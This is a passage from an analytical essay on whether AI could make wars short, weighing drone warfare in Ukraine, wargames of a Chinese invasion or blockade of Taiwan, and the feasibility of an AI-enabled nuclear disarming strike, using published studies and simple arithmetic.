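Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, proposed a theory of such stalemates in *Military Power* (2004), long before these drones existed. He argued that firepower has been deadly enough since the First World War to destroy any army that stays in the open. Armies survive by spreading out, hiding, moving in small groups while others keep the enemy under fire, and defending several lines with reserves behind them. New weapons do much more damage to forces that neglect these methods than to forces that have mastered them.

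Dispersal greatly reduces the number of soldiers each artillery shell kills. A shell that kills everyone within 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres. If soldiers stand ten metres apart, each has 100 square metres to himself, and one shell kills about 12 of them. If they stand 100 metres apart, only one shell in eight kills anybody.

Depth matters because breaking the first line achieves little if another stands behind it. In a 2023 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Biddle compared two Ukrainian offensives. Near Kharkiv in September 2022, thin Russian defences collapsed within days. In the south in the summer of 2023, Ukraine attacked several prepared lines behind minefields and gained very little. Weapons had not changed enough in nine months to explain the difference. Biddle also noted that heavy tank losses are nothing new, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the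 start of the year.

A small fight near Pokrovsk in January 2025 supports this view. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, Maurin (2026), a volunteer whose platoon fought there, describes two Ukrainian positions a few hundred metres apart. One was an open trench, 80 metres long, whose location the Russians already knew. The platoon's first eight men there were out of action in less than a day, and the next four in less than ten minutes. The other was two holes hidden in the undergrowth, with three riflemen in each and a drone to bring them water and ammunition. It held out for ten days against the same attack.

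But drones weaken one part of Biddle's argument. Spreading out helps protect soldiers from shells, which hit an area, but it doesn't save a soldier whom a drone is following. With 27,000 new drones a day, Ukraine can send several after one man, so hiding matters more than dispersal.

Biddle's theory also allows for successful attacks. Skilled attackers could advance by combining infantry, tanks and artillery, and they could break through quickly where the defence was shallow. But in 2026 tanks can barely approach the front, so the theory explains defenders' survival much better than it explains how anyone could now attack them. It also suggests that an attacker using AI would gain ground fastest against an enemy who had not yet dug in.

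### Fox's "obstructive warfare"

*Obstructive Warfare* (2024), a paper by retired US Army officer Amos Fox for the Canadian think tank CIGI, builds a theory on that early period. Fox argues that since 1914, troops under sustained "attacks from above", his term for artillery, missiles and drones, have always gone underground or into cities. The front then stops moving, and the war becomes one of attrition, with each side trying to wear the other down. AI would speed up this sequence by making movement easier to see.

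The invasion of 2022 followed it closely. Russian columns drove towards Kyiv along a few roads, where Ukrainian drones and troops found and destroyed many of them. Russia then withdrew from the north and dug in on the land it held in the south and east. Long-range Western rockets killed exposed Russian troops but won back little ground. Fox concludes that only a land force, which may include robots, can defeat another land force.

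He also warns that faster kill chains exhaust munitions. During the battle to retake Mosul in Iraq from the Islamic State, American forces nearly ran out of precision weapons several times. The American shortages of 2026 showed that he was right about expensive missiles, but the warning has not held for small drones, which Russian and Ukrainian factories make by the million. That supply lets both sides keep fighting.

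Fox's remedy is to use AI before the front becomes static. In obstructive warfare, an army would send autonomous machines far ahead of its troops. Some would collect information and feed false data into the enemy's networks, so that enemy commanders spent their time working out what was true. Others would attack units on the move, to slow them and keep them from good defensive ground. Ideally, the enemy's attack would fail before the two armies met. Fox expects much less from AI in close combat, where commanders have little time to use its advice.

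If Fox is right, AI has its best chance to shorten a war in the first days or weeks. But the defence of Kyiv suggests that obstructing an invasion may save the capital without ending the war. Ukraine stopped the Russian columns within about five weeks, largely as Fox would recommend, though people did most of the work. The war continued because Russia could dig in elsewhere.

Fox's call for larger and more heavily armoured land forces also looks doubtful now that drones destroy vehicles miles behind the front. He could answer that such forces are meant to win before drones arrive in large numbers. They would have to be ready and in place when the war starts to do that.

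### How much AI the drones use

Supporters of the hyperwar idea can object that the war in Ukraine has tested drones far more than AI. A typical attack drone has one pilot, who watches its video feed and steers it to the target by radio. Jammers often cut the link. In early 2025 Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of these drones failed to reach their targets.

One solution is a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries a signal that jammers can't block. Such drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026). The other is AI software on the drone, which steers the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked, even if the link fails. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that achieved this everywhere would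 get at least three and a half times as many hits from the same number of drones.

According to *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, AI helps drones navigate without GPS, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but it cannot yet fully replace the operator. The National Guard's preference for cables also suggests this, since a cable keeps a person in control. Ukraine's own figures suggest that its drones could become much more effective. It makes more than 800,000 drones a month and reported 54,400 Russian casualties in October, or about 15 drones made for each casualty, although many drones only watch, carry supplies or attack equipment.

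Swarms are rarer still. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with three drones. The software let the drones decide among themselves when each would strike. Nobody has yet used hundreds of coordinated drones to open a gap in a front.

A large swarm could overwhelm a position's defences, as a large missile salvo can overwhelm a fleet's. It might destroy the sensors, jammers and drone crews along a few miles of front and let ground troops pass. But if the defender also had a swarm, it could attack those troops as soon as they left cover, and the kill zone might just become deadlier.

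### What a lead on one side might do

A large lead can shorten a war. In the introduction to Jones and Daniels, Cohen contrasts the short wars of the late twentieth century, in which one side usually dominated the air, with the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, in which both sides can strike deep into enemy territory. Azerbaijan had something like that earlier dominance in 2020, when its drones destroyed Armenian forces that lacked suitable air defences. Fox cautions that the Armenians' poor tactics also contributed to these losses.

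In February 2026, after SpaceX blocked Russian troops from using its Starlink satellite internet, Russian units lost many of their links to headquarters and drones. Ukraine won back about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest advance since 2023, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). ISW thought the loss of Starlink had probably helped. Taking away one side's communications can get a front moving again, at least for a few days. But Ukraine did not break through, and the front had settled down again by the autumn.

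Leads like this tend not to last in a long war, because the enemy copies the new equipment or finds a way around it. Drones controlled by cable have already made better jamming less valuable. Much better AI might be harder to copy than a cable, but to win the war it would have to keep most of the enemy's drones away long enough for the army to cross the kill zone and supply itself on the far side.

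### Robots on the ground

Machines might cross the zone instead of people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only aerial drones and ground robots, some armed with machine guns. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and robots without any Ukrainian infantry nearby. People controlled the machines remotely in both operations, and each operation covered a small area.

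Most ground robots deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 203,000 such missions in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. This saves lives and helps small groups hold their positions for longer, so for now the robots probably do more to hold the front in place than to move it. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots", which could change this if the robots became cheap enough to lose in large numbers, though they would still be slow, visible vehicles in a zone full of drones.

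### The attack on Russian air bases in June 2025

The best-known Ukrainian drone operation took place far behind the front. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The SBU had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the last few kilometres.

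The strikes took a few hours, but Zelensky said the preparation took more than 18 months. Each drone had its own pilot, connected through the mobile phone network, and the SBU said AI took over on a planned route if the signal failed. Most of the total time went on smuggling, building and planning, so faster software could have saved very little of it.

Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. Even the lower figure was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers. But Russia kept firing missiles at Ukrainian cities that summer and advancing slowly on the ground. The operation would also be hard to repeat, since Russian guards now know to look inside trucks.

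### Running out of soldiers

The front could start moving quickly again if one army ran short of soldiers. Critical Threats reports that Russia is recruiting too few to replace its losses. Ukraine has far fewer troops than Russia. On the Western Front, the German army held out for nearly four years, then gave way in about 100 days in 1918.

AI could bring such a collapse closer. In an invented example, an army that has 300,000 soldiers to spare, loses 60,000 a month and recruits 40,000 can fight for 15 months. If better enemy drones raise its losses by a quarter, to 75,000 a month, it can fight for less than nine. Shortening the fighting by about six months is a large gain in a war of attrition, but the war would still last months, not the hours or days that hyperwar's supporters have in mind.

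## An invasion of Taiwan: why ships and soldiers take days or weeks

In Ukraine an attacker has to cross 10 to 20 miles of ground that drones can watch. An army invading Taiwan would first have to cross about 105 miles of sea, and then bring nearly all its equipment and supplies across too. China claims the island, which has 23 million people and its own elected government, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States leaves open whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. Analysts have studied this war more than any other possible war between great powers, and their wargames give some idea of how long it would take.

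### Travel times

The table gives approximate times at sea, without loading or unloading. A speed of 20 knots is about 37 kilometres an hour.

| From | Distance to Taiwan | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's coast | 170 km | 15 knots | 6 hours |
| Yokosuka, Japan | 2,100 km | 20 knots | 2.4 days |
| Hawaii | 8,100 km | 20 knots | 9 days |
| California | 10,900 km | 20 knots | 12 days |
| US East Coast, through the Suez Canal | 22,000 km | 20 knots | 25 days |

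The voyage from California would take about eight days at 30 knots. But ships without nuclear power would burn more than twice as much fuel, because fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of speed.

The United States could attack Chinese forces before those ships arrived. Bombers can fly from the American mainland to the western Pacific within a day, and the United States keeps aircraft and ships in Japan and submarines in Guam. The ships from further away would matter more if the fighting lasted weeks.

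Earlier warning would save more time than faster ships. *The First Battle of the Next War*, a wargame study for CSIS (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), assumed that the United States and Taiwan would have clear warning 14 days before the attack. Ships that left California that day would arrive two days before the invasion began. AI could spot preparations sooner in satellite images and shipping records. Leaders might still hesitate for fear of provoking the attack or causing panic, and in one variant of the game hesitation delayed American forces by two weeks.

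### What a landing fleet can carry

Cancian and colleagues estimated that China could put about 8,000 troops ashore on the first day and 16,000 in the first three and a half days. The Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day in Normandy in 1944. At China's average rate, landing 100,000 troops would take about 22 days, even if no ship sank. The estimate generously assumes that China would unload as efficiently as the Americans did late in the Second World War. In the Falklands in 1982, British forces with little recent practice unloaded about 30% more slowly.

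The crossing takes up little of this time. For example, a transport might need 12 hours to load, six to cross, 24 to wait its turn and unload off the beach, and six to return, or 48 hours in all. If software organised the queue well enough to cut the waiting and unloading to 12 hours, the round trip would fall to 36 hours. The fleet could then carry a third more each week, which would shorten the invasion but not from weeks to hours.

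Losses matter more. If a fleet can land L troops on the first day and loses a share q of its remaining ships every day, then the total it can ever land is at most

L / q

If an attacker lands 8,000 troops on the first day and loses a fifth of its ships each day, it can land at most 40,000 troops in total. If it loses a twentieth each day, it can land at most 160,000. A defender who sinks ships twice as fast therefore halves the number of troops who ever get ashore. Faster planning doesn't give the attacker any more ships.

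### What happened in the 2023 game

Cancian and colleagues war-gamed a 2026 invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games stopped after about six turns, or three weeks of fighting. Rules based on past battles and weapons data decided most results, leaving less to the umpires' opinions.

Every game opened with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese troops always got ashore, but then they needed supplies and reinforcements. The designers played three games of the version they thought most likely, and in each, American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles destroyed at least 90% of the landing fleet. Two of these games were decided within ten days. In the third, Chinese troops captured a port, but air strikes kept them from using it, and their position was hopeless after 21 days. Across the three games, an average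 of about 30,000 Chinese soldiers were left ashore, holding 7% of the island.

Most of the runs with assumptions more favourable to China had no clear winner when play stopped. Even if China had gone on to win, the designers thought that conquering the whole island would take "many months, barring a capitulation". In 21 of the 24 runs China landed in the south, where the defences were weaker, so it would have had to fight its way north past rivers, cities and mountains to reach the capital, Taipei. American forces needed nearly three months to take Okinawa, a much smaller island, in 1945.

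Scharre estimated that a ground invasion would take at least days, and perhaps a couple of weeks. In these games, that was often long enough to tell whether a landing had failed, but not to conquer the island.

The game is now partly out of date. It included only capabilities that countries had demonstrated or had firm plans to field, so it is a poor guide to large swarms or AI command. The most likely version also relied on about 3,650 long-range JASSM missiles and assumed they could hit ships at least some of the time. By November 2026 the United States had used about a third of its JASSMs in the war on Iran.

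Critics have also questioned the limit on Chinese shipping. Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025) suggests that China could send infantry in many small boats and civilian craft, leave most heavy armour at home, and support the troops with missiles and drones. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, adds that China would probably speed up its military build-up before or during the war. In the same magazine, Matthew Cancian, one of the game's designers, agreed that China could probably take Taiwan if the United States stayed out.

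Small boats would make the fleet harder to destroy, but they unload slowly. Cancian and colleagues point to Gallipoli in 1915, where the British could land only 300 to 400 tons of supplies a day. If a soldier needs 50 kilograms a day, a plausible figure for light forces, 350 tons supports 7,000 soldiers. Firing missiles from the mainland would reduce the ammunition that has to cross the strait. If that cut each soldier's needs to 20 kilograms a day, the same boats could support 17,500 soldiers, still too few to take the island from Taiwan's army. To supply more, the invaders would need to capture a port or airfield and keep it working.

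### Hellscape

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, described a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". As soon as a Chinese fleet set out, the United States would send thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines against it, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Paparo wanted to make the Chinese forces' lives "utterly miserable for a month" to gain time for a full response. Even ships from the American East Coast could arrive within that month, with about five days to spare.

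The details of the American plan are secret. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) describes a version that Taiwan could carry out alone. The report, written for Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, argues that Taiwan is better placed to do it because drones launched from the island can be smaller and cheaper than drones that have to come from American bases. The plan has four layers. The times below assume a fleet moving at 15 knots.

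| Layer | Distance from shore | Time to cross | Main weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | About 85 minutes | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | About 75 minutes | Mines and medium-range drones |
| Final run | 5 km to the beach | About 10 minutes | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles |
| Beach | On shore | Until troops break out or surrender | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles |

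A landing craft would therefore spend less than three hours under attack before it reached the beach. The large ships would stop in the middle layer to launch their landing craft and helicopters, and would have to return repeatedly with more troops. Disabling a ship for a few days could be enough to ruin the timetable.

China would jam satellite navigation and radio links, so Pettyjohn and Campbell would have the long-range drones fly to the fleet's area and attack any ship their own sensors found, rather than rely on a central AI to assign each drone the best target. This is a cruder use of AI than Allen and Husain's perfectly coordinated swarm, and it would waste weapons on decoys, but it would keep working when communications failed.

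The plan needs many weapons. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, with the drones damaging two or three of them. Taiwan has ordered 400 Harpoons, enough for eight such raids. If each raid did equally well against fresh targets, together they would damage about 80 ships. But China has more than 140 large warships as well as the 96 landing ships and ferries counted in the 2023 game. If the hits were spread evenly across this fleet, only about 33 of the 80 damaged ships would be carrying the invasion force. Once the Harpoons ran out, it would take about 400 drones to damage ten ships.

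Taiwan produces only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, though it hopes to reach 180,000 by 2028. Many of these small drones would be useful only near the beach.

*Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025) describes an older war game by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. In the game, 500 drones spread out at 30,000 feet over 10,000 square kilometres of the strait and relayed what they saw to one another. Flying high protected their links from jamming. With the drones' help, the defenders' Harpoon missiles destroyed more than 70% of the Chinese fleet. Better information can thus help defenders sink more ships with a limited supply of missiles, provided that enough of the drones survive.

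Weather could also ground drones. Bolen notes that thick fog did so for two days during the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Fog is common in the Taiwan Strait in spring, and ships could cross it several times in two days.

Taiwan may not build this defence. The Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan* argues that Taiwan's generals prefer fighters and submarines, partly because such weapons show the world that Taiwan is a proper state, and that its political parties disagree about whether China is a threat. It also expresses doubt that voters would accept the preparations, because Ukraine, the usual model, prevented a quick Russian victory but then endured more than four years of war. These are good reasons to expect delay, but they seem weaker as reasons to think Taiwan will still lack this defence in the 2030s, because drones are becoming cheaper and Taiwan has already begun to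 buy more of them.

### China's hope of a quick decision

China has strong reasons to want a short war. Paparo said in an interview that China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted forces able to overwhelm Taiwan by surprise and avoid a long war like the one in Ukraine (The Washington Times, 2024). If Taiwan surrendered within a few days, most American ships would still be on their way.

AI could plan thousands of strikes at once for China's opening attack, much as Maven did against Iran, and then search for Taiwan's hidden launchers. China's air force is already training fighter pilots with simulated drone wingmen, according to International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026). China is also developing defences against drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, April 18, 2025* (2025). China's commercial drone industry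 has no rival in Taiwan or the United States.

But the two sides have different tasks. Taiwan can defeat a landing by sinking enough ships, which is a fight between machines at short range. A drone as fast as a Shahed flies 80 kilometres in 26 minutes. If the defence worked as planned, the first wave could fail within a day. China has to get through all four layers, capture and repair a port, bring in an army and march on Taipei, and most of these steps have to happen in order. If AI removed all planning time on both sides, Taiwan's part might be over in hours, while China's would still take weeks.

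Troops who landed could also face the kind of kill zone that has stalled the front in Ukraine. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* describes a two-week exercise in which drones knocked out an American armoured brigade so fast that the organisers had to put its "destroyed" vehicles back into play.

The advantage would disappear if China destroyed most of Taiwan's drones and their crews before the crossing. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect that China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to search for launchers. They would have Taiwan accept heavy damage in the first bombardment and keep its drones hidden until the fleet sailed. If hiding them failed, China's army would cross more safely but would still need ships, ports and time.

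China might avoid most of the ground war by making Taiwan's leaders give up. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect airborne troops to attack the government in Taipei. The 2023 game, however, assumed throughout that Taiwan would keep fighting. To prepare for lost communications, Taiwan tested in August 2026 whether its commanders could improvise, and limited internet access during its drills for the first time (Lee 2026, *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility*). Killing Iran's supreme leader did not make his successors surrender, but Taiwan's government has no recent record of fighting a war, so nobody can confidently predict how it would respond.

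A failed landing would not necessarily end the war either. China would still have its missiles and factories, and its leaders might think it too dangerous to admit defeat. The designers of the 2023 game thought that after defeating the invasion, the United States would find it harder to offer terms China could accept than to round up the remaining Chinese troops.

### What robots would and would not change

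A supporter of hyperwar could object that these limits come from using human soldiers. Robots need no sleep, food or field hospitals, and they could hold a position for weeks without relief. This would help most in the first days ashore, when exhausted troops make mistakes.

By a rough estimate, replacing a soldier with a robot saves only five of the 50 kilograms of supplies that the soldier might use each day. Food and drinking water make up perhaps 12 of those kilograms, and most of the rest is fuel, ammunition and spare parts. A ground robot that draws an average of one kilowatt uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about three kilowatt-hours per litre, so the robot needs eight litres a day, which weigh about seven kilograms. The invaders might not be able to charge their robots from the local grid, since the 2023 game left Taiwan without electricity.

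Armed ground robots also take up room on the ships, often more than a soldier would. They break down and need spare parts and repairs. More capable robots may eventually do the repairs, but the parts would still have to cross the strait.

Aerial drones could ease the limit further. Attack drones can cross the strait in about an hour without taking up space on a ship. If 750 cargo drones each carried half a ton and made four trips a day, they would deliver 1,500 tons of supplies a day, enough for 30,000 soldiers at 50 kilograms each. But the drones would have to get past Taiwan's air defences. If the defenders shot down one in 20 on each trip, the cargo fleet would shrink by nearly a fifth every day.

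Even an army with plenty of supplies would have to take cities. The Modern War Institute compares an attack on Taipei to an invasion of New York. Bolen mentions an American research programme that aimed to have swarms of up to 250 machines help infantry seize eight city blocks in four to six hours. At that pace, one such force would need about 5,000 hours, or seven months, to take an imaginary city of 8,000 blocks. Fifty such forces working at once would need about four days, if nobody retook the blocks behind them. But the attacker would first have to get their machines, up to 12,500 in all, to the city.

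After that China would have to control the population. A common rule of thumb is that an occupation needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. For Taiwan's 23 million people that is 460,000, and landing them at the 2023 game's opening rate would take about 100 days. Captured ports would speed up the landings, and cameras and robots could replace many guards. China could also use Taiwan's own police if they cooperated. If they refused and part of the population resisted, machines could find and kill fighters faster than soldiers do, but machines alone would not get people to go to work or obey a new government. The resisters would have trouble too, because little outside help could reach an island that China had surrounded.

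### Blockade

China could instead stop ships from reaching Taiwan and wait. This would spare its army a dangerous landing, but China would give up the hope of winning quickly.

CSIS's *Lights Out?*, a set of 26 blockade wargames, found that energy was the most promising target. Gas generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, and the island usually stores only enough for about 11 days. If half the normal deliveries got through, that stock would last about 22 days. If Taiwan also halved its gas use, the supply would last indefinitely, but factories and homes would have much less power. Coal and oil stocks last longer.

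The games also suggested that a blockade would be demanding and dangerous for China. Once American ships escorted tankers, either side might fire, and the fighting could grow into a large war, including the missile exchange that China had hoped to avoid.

Some exercises in 2026 looked at pressure on a smaller scale. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July game at CSIS in which members of the US Congress had to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The organisers of another exercise that autumn warned that China could disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting an open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such cyberattacks could make a blockade hurt sooner, for example by shutting down a gas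 terminal whose tanks were still full.

AI could help China's navy intercept more tankers and help Taiwan's allies find gaps in the patrols. But unless cyberattacks or missiles destroyed Taiwan's fuel stores, even a perfect blockade would work only as fast as Taiwan used them up, and its government could hold out for some time after that.

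## A disarming strike with far superior AI

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would probably take weeks or months, and both China and the United States could threaten to use nuclear weapons before accepting defeat. The argument for a much shorter war assumes that one country gets far enough ahead in AI to remove its opponent's nuclear threat. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a disarming strike that could start and end a war between great powers "in a matter of hours". A country that had lost its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, would have to surrender or face the attacker's remaining weapons.

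### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known case for such an advantage comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It has four steps:

1. Automated research: once AI surpasses the best scientists, a country can run billions of copies of it and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.
2. Robot factories: the same AI solves robotics, robots build more robots, and the factories turn out billions of drones.
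3. Detection: better sensors and analysis find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Tiny drones might also cross the border unseen and sabotage the weapons.
4. Missile defence: the factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival has left.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance". If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might achieve this through hacking and small drone swarms that threatened the rival's leaders. These figures measure the lead a country would need, not how long the war would last.

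He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- or 30-year lead in technology won the ground war in 100 hours. But months of deployment and bombing came first, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also cites the interception of 99% of the missiles and drones that Iran launched at Israel in April 2024. Israel withstood the 32 missiles that reached one of its air bases that October only because they carried ordinary explosives.

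### What the strike has to achieve

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker can remove a country's second-strike capability by destroying its weapons, cutting its leaders off from them, intercepting its retaliatory missiles, or combining these methods.

| Target | What protects it | How AI might help the attacker |
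|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Thick concrete, and the ability to launch within minutes | More accurate missiles that arrive with less warning |
| Mobile launchers | Movement, nets, tunnels and decoys | Faster searches of satellite images |
| Submarines at sea | Tens of millions of square miles of noisy water | Combining sonar, magnetic readings and radar images of wakes |
| Command networks | Bunkers up to 700 metres deep and duplicate communications | Cyberattacks that delay the order to retaliate |

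Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without either crew detecting the other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a disarming strike that misses even one submarine may fail.

Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation even if its leaders were killed. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that assumes very advanced AI, an attack on command networks would give the attacker only minutes or hours to hunt for the remaining weapons.

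The opening strike would take minutes, but finding and intercepting whatever survived it could take hours. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a submarine's missile on a low path would take about ten minutes to reach even targets far inland. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes. Leaders would probably need at least 15 minutes to interpret the warning and order a reply.

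The shortest version of this war would have to begin as a complete surprise, because in a crisis Russia and China would disperse their mobile launchers and submarines. In peacetime they keep the launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea, so most of their weapons are in known places. Even so, a 2006 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which Pimpale cites, counted 799 points to hit in Russia and found that hitting them would take 2,890 warheads.

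### How many warheads survive

If an attacker destroys each of N warheads with probability p, the average number of survivors is

N × (1 − p)

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, about 15 survive on average. At 99%, about three survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 is still only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if each outcome is independent. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.965% chance against each warhead, or one failure in roughly 2,850 attempts.

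The last two figures assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. Suppose that 100 of the 300 warheads are on one submarine, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking it. The average is still 15 survivors, but there will usually be about ten, and one time in 20 there will be about 110. Launchers on land can also survive in groups. If the attacker's software cannot recognise launchers under a new kind of netting, it may miss all of them.

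Experts disagree about whether it matters if a few nuclear weapons survive a disarming strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think it does, because the United States would be devastated if 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, so destroying the other 90% would achieve little. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That is a good reason to strike if a government is sure a nuclear attack is coming, but a government choosing war in peacetime has to compare losing two cities with losing none.

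Missile defence might stop the surviving warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. If it fired about three at each of 15 warheads, one or two warheads would get through on average. If there were only three warheads, the interceptors would almost certainly stop them all. A strike that destroys 99% of an arsenal and a modest missile defence could therefore succeed together, though neither would be enough alone.

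Decoys largely undo this. If every warhead travels with nine decoys that the defenders cannot tell apart from it, the 44 interceptors face 150 objects instead of 15, and about 13 of the 15 warheads get through. Even with only three warheads, each with nine decoys, about one gets through. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need data on the enemy's decoys. Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data or to corrupt it by staging misleading missile tests.

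### The years before the strike

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare once its AI lead was large enough, and sets the scenario in the mid-2030s. AI would do most of the design work, paperwork and project management, which would make satellites, missiles and interceptors much cheaper. The scenario doesn't require superintelligence or robots.

Prices matter because each side can respond to the other's purchases. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses a spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win. But if misses and decoys meant that stopping one missile took ten interceptors, the two sides would be spending the same amount.

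Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies suggest a smaller saving than that hundredfold cut, or even the tenfold cut predicted for military hardware in general. Research and administration make up 50–70% of the companies' spending. If AI did all of that work for free, rockets would cost a third to a half as much. Any further saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some there, because the price of specialised parts also includes a lot of design and testing.

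The largest project would be a fleet of interceptors in orbit. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, so Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes about 10,000 interceptors, and stopping ten launched from the same place takes 100,000. The estimated cost is about $20 billion, assuming that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit falls from about $1,600 to $100 and that each interceptor costs $100,000. Winter-Levy, by contrast, mentioned American discussions of spending $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

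Whatever the interceptors cost, rivals would notice the launches before they were all in orbit. If each interceptor weighs a tonne, launching 100,000 of them would take 1,000 rockets carrying 100 tonnes each, or eleven months at three launches a day. Pimpale notes that a country could disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres, but a single spy could expose the plan.

Robot factories would take longer to make a difference. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Today there aren't enough workers to run many more factories, so most output goes to consumption. If machines did all the work, the economy could use its output to build more machines and double roughly every year. But the first doubling would take several years,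 because there are few robots and machine tools to start with. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

If two economies start at the same size and both double every d years, the one that begins t years earlier produces

2^(t/d)

times as much as the other. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China in AI at about seven months, which would mean one and a half times. Neither comes close to thousands of interceptors for every missile.

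Robot production is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of precision gears limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times current output. A thirtyfold increase requires about five doublings, which would take 15 years at today's pace or five years at Binder's. *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that robots will lag behind AI, because building robots that build more robots takes longer than using AI to improve AI.

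A lead of a few months could therefore help mainly through software, such as cyberattacks or better analysis of existing intelligence. Any other approach requires a lead that lasts longer than the build-up. A rival seven months behind would match the leader's current AI, and could use it to protect its weapons, long before a two-to-five-year build-up was finished.

The exception is AI that improves itself so quickly that the gap keeps widening. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale distinguishes a fast takeoff, where AI goes from human level to far beyond it in hours to weeks, from a slow one, which takes months to years. Pimpale expects current methods to produce a slow takeoff at best, with several projects advancing together. If that forecast is wrong, Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger.

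### Whether a leader would take the risk

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a disarming strike was "super unlikely". The attacker would need to know where every mobile missile was in real time, and have defences that could stop the one or two that escaped the strike. It would also need enough confidence to act, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

No country could fully rehearse a disarming strike. A navy can practise finding its own submarines, but it cannot test whether it would sink all of a rival's at once, and testing a cyberattack on a real nuclear command network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. A president who ordered the strike would be risking American cities if the system had mistaken even one decoy for a real weapon. A long record of correct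 answers on other questions would be some reason to trust the system, but China would be trying hard to deceive it on this one.

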